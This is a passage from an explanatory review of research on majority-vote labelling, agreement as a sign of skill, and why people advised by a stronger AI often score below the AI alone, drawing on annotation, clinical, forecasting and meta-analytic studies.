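| Hidden Agenda (deception detection) | 77.8% | 83.3% | +5.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.5% | 12.5% | +3.0 |
| Web of Lies (deception detection) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception detection) | 43.8% | 42.2% | −1.6 |

The majority did better than individuals on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, even though individuals were usually wrong. These questions have several options or ask for a written answer, so people who are wrong can give different answers while those who are right give the same one. The majority did slightly worse on SHADE-Arena, but only by about one item out of 64. Two of the three deception sets showed no gain. That might be chance, or a good deception might fool most people in the same way.

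Even with these gains, the majority label scored lower than the AI alone everywhere except on Hidden Agenda and the 280 sentences chosen because the AI was unsure.

### Agreement as a sign of skill

Comparing a person's accuracy with the majority's requires the ground truth, which labelling projects often lack. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, showed that agreement between people can partly take its place. Take a yes-or-no task, a person i who is right with probability pᵢ, and a benchmark judge who is right with probability p. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent:

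expected agreement = p·pᵢ + (1 − p)(1 − pᵢ)

If the benchmark judge is right 80% of the time, a person who is right 90% of the time will agree with the judge in 74% of cases, and a person who is right 60% of the time will agree in 56%, so higher agreement indicates higher accuracy. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time, the more accurate person agrees less often, in 42% of cases compared with 48%. If the judge is right exactly half the time, everyone agrees with it in 50% of cases, so agreement rates can't be used to compare people's accuracy.

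Since nobody may know how good a particular judge is, Kurvers and colleagues compared each person with everybody else in the group. The same condition then applies to the group's average accuracy, which has to be above one half. They tested the idea on four existing datasets in which the truth was known independently of the participants, for example because a patient developed cancer within a year. The figures below are rank correlations between how often a person agreed with the others and how accurate the person was, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical:

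- 101 radiologists reading 155 mammograms: 0.56
- 40 dermatologists judging 108 skin lesions: 0.83
- 90 forecasters predicting 94 geopolitical events: 0.84
- 99 people deciding which of two cities is larger, 1,000 times each: 0.84

Around 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better performers. Accurate people made more similar decisions than inaccurate people, who went wrong in many different ways.

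Kurvers and colleagues also formed random groups of three and found that majorities were more accurate in groups whose members agreed often than in groups whose members often disagreed. People agree more when they share a mistake, which makes a majority less accurate, but they also agree more when they are skilled, and skill evidently mattered more in these datasets. Kurvers and colleagues warn that the relationship can break down when the decisions of some subgroup of people, or on some subgroup of cases, are unusually correlated. For example, doctors who all learned the same bad habit from one teacher could agree often and still be wrong.

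The method also estimates a person's overall accuracy, not whether they are right about a particular case. A radiologist who disagrees with colleagues more often than most has reason to doubt their own judgement in general, but may still be the one who has seen the tumour on a particular mammogram. Kurvers and colleagues found that, in the cases most people got wrong, agreement with others was no longer associated with accuracy.

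### Questions most people get wrong

On some questions, most people choose the wrong answer. Most people correctly choose Oslo over Copenhagen as the capital of Norway, but many choose Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a majority label would repeat that error.

Koriat found that trusting the most confident person makes decisions worse when the majority is wrong, because people's confidence followed how popular their answer was, whether or not it was right. In the experiments with lines and shapes, Koriat formed artificial pairs of participants and took the more confident answer to each item. On items that most people got right, this rule scored 85.9%, compared with 82.5% for the better member of the pair. On items that most people got wrong, it scored 19.9%, below even the weaker member at 25.2%. Taking the less confident answer worked best on those items, scoring 31.9%.

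Koriat's explanation is that people answering a question draw on much the same clues, and feel confident when the clues that come to mind agree. Most of the clues usually point to the truth, but for a misleading question they point away from it, so people are confident and wrong. Neither the votes nor the confidence ratings distinguish misleading questions from ordinary ones.

Discussion also failed to help on items that most people got wrong. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat had 40 pairs of students judge the lengths of lines, first separately and then together. Half of the 16 items were ones that most people had got right in an earlier study, and half were ones that most had got wrong. Talking made the pairs more accurate on the first half and less accurate on the second. Both changes were larger than those produced by taking the more confident partner's answer on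 each item. After talking, the students were also more confident in their wrong answers on the second half. A second experiment, with true-or-false questions about geography, gave very similar results.

There is an exception for problems where one person can show another why an answer is wrong. Koriat describes experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which many participants switched to the right answer on reasoning problems after reading an argument for it, however confident they had been in their first answer. A majority label can't have this effect because it doesn't include the reasons for the answer.

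Kurvers and colleagues mention another possible solution, which is to also ask people what they think others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. People who know that Australia's capital is Canberra may well expect most others to say Sydney, while people who believe it is Sydney tend to assume that others agree. Canberra then gets more votes than the group predicted, even if it loses the vote. This method requires an extra question for every item and at least a few people who know the answer.

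### Rare cases and missed positives

A group that is usually right can still mislabel most of the cases that matter. When something is rare, people get used to answering "no" and miss a larger share of the real examples. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs in tasks such as airport baggage screening and radiology.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and other cells. When only 10% of the images showed blast cells, individual students missed 51.1% of them. Majority voting begins to do harm when the average voter is right less than half the time, as the students were on the blast images. The majority label missed a larger share of the blast cells than individuals did, and the share rose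 as they increased the number of labels per image from one to seven.

False alarms fell at the same time. Because nine out of ten images showed harmless cells, the majority label's overall accuracy could improve even as it missed more cancer. People who checked only overall accuracy might conclude that the extra labels were helping.

At less extreme rates, pooling helped with both kinds of error. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images, 20% of the unlabelled images showed blast cells. Participants also saw images with known answers and received feedback on them. When the feedback images had the same 20% rate, individuals who gave yes-or-no answers missed roughly 35–40% of the blast cells, and the pooled answers of nine people missed 28%. When Epping and colleagues made half of the feedback images blast cells, misses fell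 but false alarms rose.

They got the best results by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and then correcting them. The correction uses the images with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, in

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. A positive β moves every estimate upwards. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1.7, an estimate of 36% becomes 75%. That is about the size of correction the crowd needed, since roughly three-quarters of the images that it rated at around 36% really were blast cells.

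Correcting each participant separately was not enough, and with the 20% feedback it raised individuals' miss rate to nearly 60%. When Epping and colleagues also corrected the pooled probabilities, the share of missed blast cells fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The crowd's answers contained the information needed to find most of the cancer cells, but a simple vote discarded much of it. The correction requires some images with known answers, so a project that has only its own labels can't use it.

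### Questions where the minority is not mistaken

Using a vote to remove errors assumes that people who disagree with the majority are wrong. Suppose five people say whether a joke offends them, and two say yes. The majority label is "not offensive". If those two change their answers to match, nobody has become more accurate, and the dataset no longer shows that two out of five people took offence.

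Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, point out that researchers studying subjects like hate speech may want the range of views, and that some traditions of qualitative research welcome disagreement between annotators because it widens the analysis. Jain and colleagues note that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about their own preferences. Likewise, a person is more accurate about their own preferences than a majority of other people.

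The usefulness of the majority label depends heavily on how the project words the question. A labeller who is asked "Would most people find this offensive?" has to predict other people's reactions, and the majority label of a large and representative group is very good evidence of those. If the question is "Does this offend you?", the labeller is reporting their own reaction, and nobody else can correct that report. Many labelling tasks ask only whether a text "is offensive", which leaves it unclear which question the labeller should answer.

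### Second opinions next to AI advice

People tend to follow others too little, even when doing so would help. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reviews psychological research in which one person receives advice from another and then makes the decision. People can partly tell good advice from bad, but they give too much weight to their own opinion and discount advice that is far from it. They also sometimes rely too much on poor advice. Research in this field has often found that advice from several independent people improves decisions.

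Lu and colleagues tested whether a second opinion also helps someone who already has advice from an AI. In their first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The reviewer's star rating was the ground truth. Everyone saw the predictions of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20, and some participants also saw another worker's answer. Depending on the group, this second opinion agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews.

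The second opinions made people follow the AI less, both when it was wrong (less over-reliance) and when it was right (more under-reliance). These changes were largest where the peers disagreed with the AI most often. Accuracy did not change significantly. People became more confident in their right answers, and those whose peers often disagreed with the AI took longer to decide. In a second experiment, with 516 participants, the effects were much the same when Lu and colleagues presented the second opinion as coming from another AI.

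Each participant saw the answer of only one peer, and some of the peers were poor, so this does not show that a majority label would be useless next to AI advice. If the AI is right on 15 of 20 reviews, a peer who agrees with it on only six can be right on at most 11, or 55%, which is barely better than chance. Participants also had no record of anyone's accuracy. A majority label from several competent people would have been a much better second opinion.

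In a third experiment, 336 participants could ask for the second opinion when they wanted it. Among those who asked at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the peers agreed with the AI fairly often. This comparison is weaker than the others because people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. Still, it fits what Lu and colleagues found when they investigated the disappointing results. Unrequested opinions often disagreed with the AI on reviews it had got right, which led people to reject good advice.

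### An AI that stands in for the majority

When there are no other labellers to consult, as is often the case, an AI trained on many people's labels can do a similar job. It can even be more accurate than any of the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when this happens.

A model trained to imitate a group learns how often its members give each answer. Suppose 60% of labellers correctly call a certain kind of review positive. The model will learn to give "positive" a probability of 60%. If it picks its answers at random in those proportions, it will be right 60% of the time on such reviews, like the average labeller. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that answers this way can never beat the best person in its training data, at least when everyone labels the same mix of cases. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, it will get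 every such review right. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the people who produced the data.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the next move in chess games on Lichess, limiting each model to games between players below a certain rating. At a very low temperature, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move, but different players blunder in different places, so the most common move is usually reasonable.

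A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. Their theory applies only if different players make different errors, and the same is true of the vote of three.

The improvement can be very large when wrong answers are scattered. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented many facts about fictional people and places and created 100 simulated experts, who each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. For each fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 spread their answers over many different errors.

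Abreu and colleagues caution that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so averaging their answers may not remove them. A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so the most common answer to a legal question in the training data may come from lawyers. This helps a chatbot trained on the internet more than it helps a model trained on an annotation project, where the platform usually decides who labels what. Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can outdo all its sources by combining facts when no single expert knew all of them.

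Unlike a real majority, a model trained on many people's labels can give a second opinion even if few people have labelled that case, because it pools labels across similar cases. But it keeps many of the majority's faults. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on their crowd labels. The yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the blast cells, and the networks trained on them missed 24%, so training removed only a little of the error.

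Averaging is only part of why current AI systems outperform human labellers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave aside the further training that chatbots receive after learning to imitate text.

### When AI suggestions shape the majority

All of this assumes that people label the cases before they see the AI's labels. To save time, projects increasingly give annotators an AI's suggested labels to check. The majority label then partly reflects the AI's suggestions, so agreement between it and the AI is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

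Schroeder and colleagues measured this in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people marked which of 20 themes, such as stress and fear or mistrust of vaccines, applied to each quote. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

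All five annotators chose 8% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they had not seen its suggestions, and 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Under the usual rule, which accepts a label if at least three of the five annotators choose it, the overlap with GPT-4's labels rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase.

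Annotators who saw the suggestions did not work faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain why they accepted so many suggestions.

Five people who have seen the same AI suggestion no longer vote independently. If they all accept it, their five votes amount to one opinion, the AI's. Someone who saw only the labels would take the higher agreement between annotators as a sign of better quality, which it normally is.

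The problem gets worse when a project uses such labels to test the AI. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure that is 1 when a model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions, though its answers were the same in both cases. The open model Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same test.

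Some of the suggestions may have been improvements, since the themes were open to interpretation, unaided annotators often disagreed, and the study had no ground truth apart from people's labels. But the suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Without them, the majority of annotators found only four quotes in which someone based their vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority found 19 such quotes, and the motive tied for second most common.

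## Why a person advised by a stronger AI often does worse than the AI alone

An annotator who accepts every AI suggestion scores the same as the AI. Most people accept some suggestions and reject others, so when the AI is the better judge, they usually score higher than they would alone but lower than the AI.

### What it takes to beat the AI

The 1,000 yes-or-no cases in the first section show why. The AI is 85% accurate and the person is 75% accurate. They disagree on 240 cases, of which the AI gets 170 right and the person gets the other 70 right. We assume that people keep any answer the AI agrees with, so its advice can change their accuracy only on the cases where they disagree.

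If a person sides with the AI in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, they get 102 of the 170 cases where only the AI was right and 28 of the 70 where only the person was right. Adding the 680 cases that both had right from the start gives 810, or 81%, which is four points below the AI. Siding with the AI in another 10% of disagreements adds one point, so the person reaches the AI's 85% only by always siding with it.

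To beat the AI, a person has to be able to tell right advice from wrong advice, at least to some extent. Let a be the share of right advice that the person accepts in the 170 cases, and b the share of wrong advice that the person accepts in the 70. The number of right answers is 680 + 170a + 70(1 − b), which exceeds the AI's 850 when

70(1 − b) > 170(1 − a).

The left side is the number of AI errors the person avoids, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers the person rejects. Because 170 is much larger than 70, rejecting good advice loses many correct answers.

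| Right advice accepted | Right answers thrown away | Wrong advice the person must reject to match the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.5 | 12% |
| 90% | 17 | 24% |
| 80% | 34 | 49% |
| 70% | 51 | 73% |
| 60% | 68 | 97% |

A person who accepts less than about 59% of the AI's correct advice can't match its accuracy, even if they reject all of its wrong advice. Someone who accepts 80% of the correct advice and only 50% of the wrong advice is clearly good at telling the two apart, but scores 85.1%, only 0.1 percentage points higher than the AI alone.

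Improving on the AI's answers gets harder as the AI gets more accurate. Suppose the AI reaches 95% accuracy and the person is still right on the same proportion of its errors. There are then about 23 cases where the person could correct the AI and about 223 where the person could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A person who accepts 90% of the right advice would have to reject 96% of the wrong advice to match the AI's accuracy.

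### Eight patterns of reliance

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this kind of count into a general test. For each case they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. This gives eight patterns:

| Pattern | What the person did |
|---|---|
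| 111 | Kept a right answer that the AI supported |
| 110 | Abandoned a right answer that the AI supported |
| 101 | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
| 100 | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice (over-reliance) |
| 011 | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice |
| 010 | Kept a wrong answer against right advice (under-reliance) |
| 001 | Found the right answer after both had been wrong |
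| 000 | Stayed wrong along with the AI |

The aided person beats the AI if they correct more of its wrong answers than they replace right ones with wrong ones. They beat their own unaided performance if advice changes more of their answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Complementarity means beating both the AI and the person alone, so it requires both conditions.

If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, patterns 110 and 001 don't occur, and the conditions become simpler. Pattern 101 must be more common than 010, and 011 must be more common than 100. Campagner and colleagues call the first condition Human Correction and the second Algorithmic Correction. They prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition implies the second, so only Human Correction needs to be checked.

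Human Correction restates the inequality from the 1,000 cases. People must be right more than half the time when they overrule the AI, but they don't have to catch most of its errors. Someone who overrules the AI only ten times in 1,000 cases, and is right in six of them, achieves complementarity by getting two more cases right than the AI would alone.

A more common standard for good reliance is accepting most of the right advice and rejecting most of the wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues show that meeting this standard doesn't guarantee complementarity. In the 1,000 cases, someone who accepts 60% of the right advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice meets it but scores 82.4%, which is still below the AI's score.

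Knowing how accurate the AI is overall doesn't help much either. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a rule for combining answers generally can't achieve complementarity if it uses only the two overall accuracies. The person needs some clue about the particular case. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example in 1954. A formula may predict well whether someone will go to the cinema, but an observer who knows that person has just broken a leg should ignore it. Such exceptions exist, but people also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

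Metacognitive sensitivity, which means being more confident when one is right than when one is wrong, helps a person decide when to overrule the AI and when to defer to it. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of such pairs, treats it as one of the main quantities, along with the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's.

### Seven clinical datasets and the dominance trap

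Campagner and colleagues used seven existing datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis. They counted how often each of the eight patterns occurred. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts and cover only cases where either the clinician's first answer or the AI's was correct, but not both.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right advice rejected | Right when overruling the AI |
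|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 46% |
| ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Inflammatory lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 83% |

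Complementarity occurred in all three datasets where the clinicians outperformed the AI, but in none of the first four, where the AI outperformed the clinicians. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven, so the clinicians always gained something from the advice. In the first four, however, they were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI.

Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap. They argue that a strong AI discourages people from stepping in, so they stop providing the corrections that complementarity requires. The counts don't really support this explanation. In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in about 85% to 91% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they had been right, so they hadn't stopped correcting it. But they also kept their own answer in 59% to 84% of the cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong. On the colonoscopy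 videos, they overruled the AI 1,059 times and were right only 410 times. The clinicians seem to have fallen short because overruling a strong AI is usually a mistake and they did it too often.

In all seven datasets, the clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice. This study design may have made them more attached to their initial diagnoses.

For the small bowel, the clinicians finished only 21 right answers behind the AI out of 4,480, so slightly better choices would have closed the gap. The spinal X-rays had the largest gain, but that dataset has only 288 answers from seven orthopaedists. The orthopaedists also didn't always keep answers that the AI supported. They abandoned 16 such answers that were right and found 10 right answers that both they and the AI had missed, a net loss of six. They gained far more from disagreements, where they rejected wrong advice 45 times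 and right advice only nine times.

These datasets can't show that the AI's greater accuracy caused the failures, because the tasks and clinicians also differed between datasets. Five of the seven AIs were simulated, and the two real ones, for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, were less accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of their theory rather than a controlled test.

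### Counting the same information twice

People can also misuse good advice without rejecting it. If a doctor and an AI have both looked at the same blood test, the AI's agreement partly repeats evidence the doctor already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat the advice as independent of what they already know, which is called correlation neglect.

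In one example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A patient with one flag has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the doctor and the AI work from independent evidence, a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance. But if the AI reads the same scan as the doctor and always flags the same patients, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe the chance is 83.1% and may start an unnecessary treatment.

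Amin and colleagues work out the general effect for someone estimating an unknown number. The world contains many small clues, of which the person has seen some and the AI has seen some. They measure information by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Write τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the precision of the person's clues and τ_A for the precision of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The expected squared errors are then:

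- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- aided person who ignores the overlap: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first part of the last formula is the error the person would make if the clues were independent. The second part is the extra error caused by the overlap. Some of that extra error is unavoidable, because shared clues bring no new information, and the rest comes from counting them twice.

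In this model, a person who correctly allowed for the overlap between their own clues and the AI's would never do worse for seeing its advice. If each side also had some clues the other lacked, the advised person would do better than either the AI or the person alone. A pair therefore does worse than the AI alone only because the person uses the advice badly.

How badly a person with AI advice does depends on the overlap and on how good the AI is. The figures below are for a person whose clues are worth as much as the common knowledge (τ₀ = τ_H = 1), so an AI with a precision of 1 is exactly as good as the person.

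| Overlap | Person alone does best | Aided person does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.45) | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Middle (λ = 0.67) | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (λ = 0.85) | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap between the AI's information and the person's is low, most of what the AI offers is new, so even a weak AI helps, and the pair keeps its advantage until the AI is well ahead of the person. When the overlap is middling, a weak AI does harm because it mostly repeats what the person already knows and makes them overconfident in it, while a somewhat better AI adds enough new information to make up for this. When the overlap is high, the pair is never the best choice, and the decision should go to whichever of the two is better alone. The boundary between low and middling overlap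 is always 0.5. The boundary between middling and high is 0.75 in this example, and it rises when the person knows more relative to the common knowledge.

In all three regimes, the AI alone eventually performs best. Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The second condition is important because a person who learned to discount repeated evidence would remain useful. They suggest training people to do this, designing interfaces that separate new information from old, and building AI systems to predict what people miss.

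The prediction also assumes that the overlap stays about the same as AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify this by supposing that the AI draws more and more clues from a fixed pool, of which the person already has a certain share. Rearranging their formulas shows that the AI alone beats the aided person only when

2λτ_A > τ_H (1 + τ_H / (τ₀ + τ_A)).

Here λτ_A is the information that the two share, so the AI must have acquired more than half of what the person knows. This may never happen if a doctor learns mostly from talking to and examining patients and none of that information reaches the AI. Even if the AI became excellent with the data it has, the aided doctor would still do better than the AI alone, despite some double-counting.

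Nobody has yet shown which regime real tasks fall into, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap to future work. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that research on people and language models has mostly compared their accuracy and paid less attention to how their errors are distributed. The person in the model is also unusual in knowing exactly how accurate the AI is and giving it full credit for that. The clinicians in the four failures above had a different problem, because they mostly kept their own answers.

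### The average over 106 experiments

The largest body of evidence is in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

| Which comparisons | People with AI compared with | Average difference (Hedges' g) |
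|---|---|---|
| All | The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| People more accurate than the AI | People alone | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than people | AI alone | −0.54 |
| AI more accurate than people | People alone | +0.74 |

The last two rows describe the same experiments. When the AI was stronger, people gained a lot from its help but still did much worse than the AI alone. People who were better than the AI also did better with its help than without it, so a pair's score cannot simply be the average of the person's and the AI's separate scores.

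People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. Their paper suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why bird-watchers in one study did better with help from an AI that was less accurate than they were, while people judging hotel reviews with help from a more accurate AI did worse than that AI alone.

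The results could differ even if people behaved the same way in both situations. In the original 1,000 cases, a person who accepts 40% of right advice and rejects 90% of wrong advice, roughly like the clinicians above, would score 81.1%, four points below the AI. If the two accuracies were swapped, so that the person was right on 850 cases and the AI on 750, the same habits would give 86.1%, a point above the person's own score, because rejecting advice does little harm when the person is usually right.

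The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system, because results varied a great deal between comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of this variation reflects something other than chance in sampling participants. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from fixed options, and their average was −0.27. For tasks such as writing, the average was +0.19, but with only 34 comparisons this could be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

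Selective publication probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because journals and researchers would be more likely to favour experiments in which people and AI did well together, which would raise the average. Vaccaro and colleagues did find signs of this bias in the comparisons with people alone, so AI may help people somewhat less than it appears to.

### Studies since June 2023

The review's newest studies were already more than a year old when MIT Sloan (2024) announced its publication in October 2024. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the review's experiments came before today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The shortfall might also be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

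The later evidence doesn't continue that trend. The 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues again found a shortfall (g = −0.35 across 54 experiments). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the shortfall to −0.20, about the same as in the older studies. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models.

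Experiments may also understate how well people would do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned whether they were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case.

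With such feedback, the average difference from the better partner was +0.12, compared with −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. The evidence was stronger among studies that also explained the AI's answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study had varied the feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways.

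In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned over time to side with a better AI, provided they had useful information. Amin and colleagues' forecast leaves out this kind of improvement. But learning that the AI is usually right can only bring people up to its level. To do better than the AI, they have to learn where it goes wrong, and a strong AI makes few mistakes for them to learn from.

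Some newer work does find that people and AI do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made the final decisions about stock after a language model had worked from an optimisation program's recommendations. Averaged over three test scenarios, they scored 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 for the better of two alternatives, in which only people or only the language model worked from the program's recommendations.

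### Cases that differ from the training data

Most experiments test the AI on cases much like those it was trained on, where it performs best. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argued that such tests leave people little to contribute. They expected people to handle unfamiliar kinds of cases better than the AI, which would close the gap between the AI alone and a person it advises.

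Liu and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in the second, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For these two tasks, the researchers trained the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, then tested it on younger defendants as well. In the third task, participants read a short biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. The AI had trained on longer biographies, so the unfamiliar cases were shorter. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

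| Task | Familiar cases: person alone | Familiar cases: AI alone | Unfamiliar cases: person alone | Unfamiliar cases: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, participants scored below the AI in every version of the experiment, with or without its advice. On unfamiliar cases, this gap was smaller in all three tasks. In the two tasks about defendants, it almost disappeared. Some groups did slightly better than the AI in those tasks, but never by a statistically significant margin. In the task about professions, participants still scored clearly below the AI.

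The AI itself had become much less accurate, which makes the smaller shortfall less encouraging. On younger defendants it was right about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so a person and AI who together match that accuracy do little better than guessing. The AI in these experiments was also a simple statistical model, and a modern one might lose less accuracy on unfamiliar cases.

When predicting whether defendants would break their release terms, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. They also agreed less often with its right predictions, which cancelled part of the benefit. On familiar cases, they agreed with wrong predictions at least as often as with right ones, and so showed no sign of being able to tell the two apart.

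With professions, participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones. They agreed with the right ones about 20 percentage points more often on familiar cases, and up to 40 points more often on unfamiliar ones. On the shorter biographies, they accepted more of the right advice and hardly any more or less of the wrong advice. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer biographies had made people more confident in their own answers, and so more willing to overrule an AI that was right. Participants' ability to tell good advice from bad still wasn't enough to overcome the AI's lead of 20.6 points on familiar cases and 8.2 on unfamiliar ones.

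Even when the AI is only slightly better than the person, combining them may not help. Bansal and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone at judging beer reviews and answering law-school admission questions, and suggested this was because the two were fairly close in accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' later experiment, people and AI were within a point of each other on the younger defendants' release terms, but combining them still brought no clear gain.

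## What happened when doctors and forecasters worked with stronger AI

In several trials with doctors, the AI working alone scored well above them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient's history, examination and test results. All of the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

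Doctors' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was two points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial showed no clear benefit. GPT-4 alone, run three times on each vignette, had a median score of 92%.

These percentages are scores on a 19-point rubric, not shares of correct diagnoses. The rubric gave three points for naming plausible diagnoses, 12 for listing evidence for and against them, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. A doctor who reached the right diagnosis but wrote little would score badly, while a chatbot can easily produce long lists of evidence. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with either harm or a large benefit.

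Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains part of the gap. They had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone over several attempts, whereas the doctors wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used a tool like it at most once before. The doctors also didn't commit to an answer before consulting GPT-4. The scores therefore don't show whether doctors rejected good advice from GPT-4 or never got it.

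### A tool designed for disagreement

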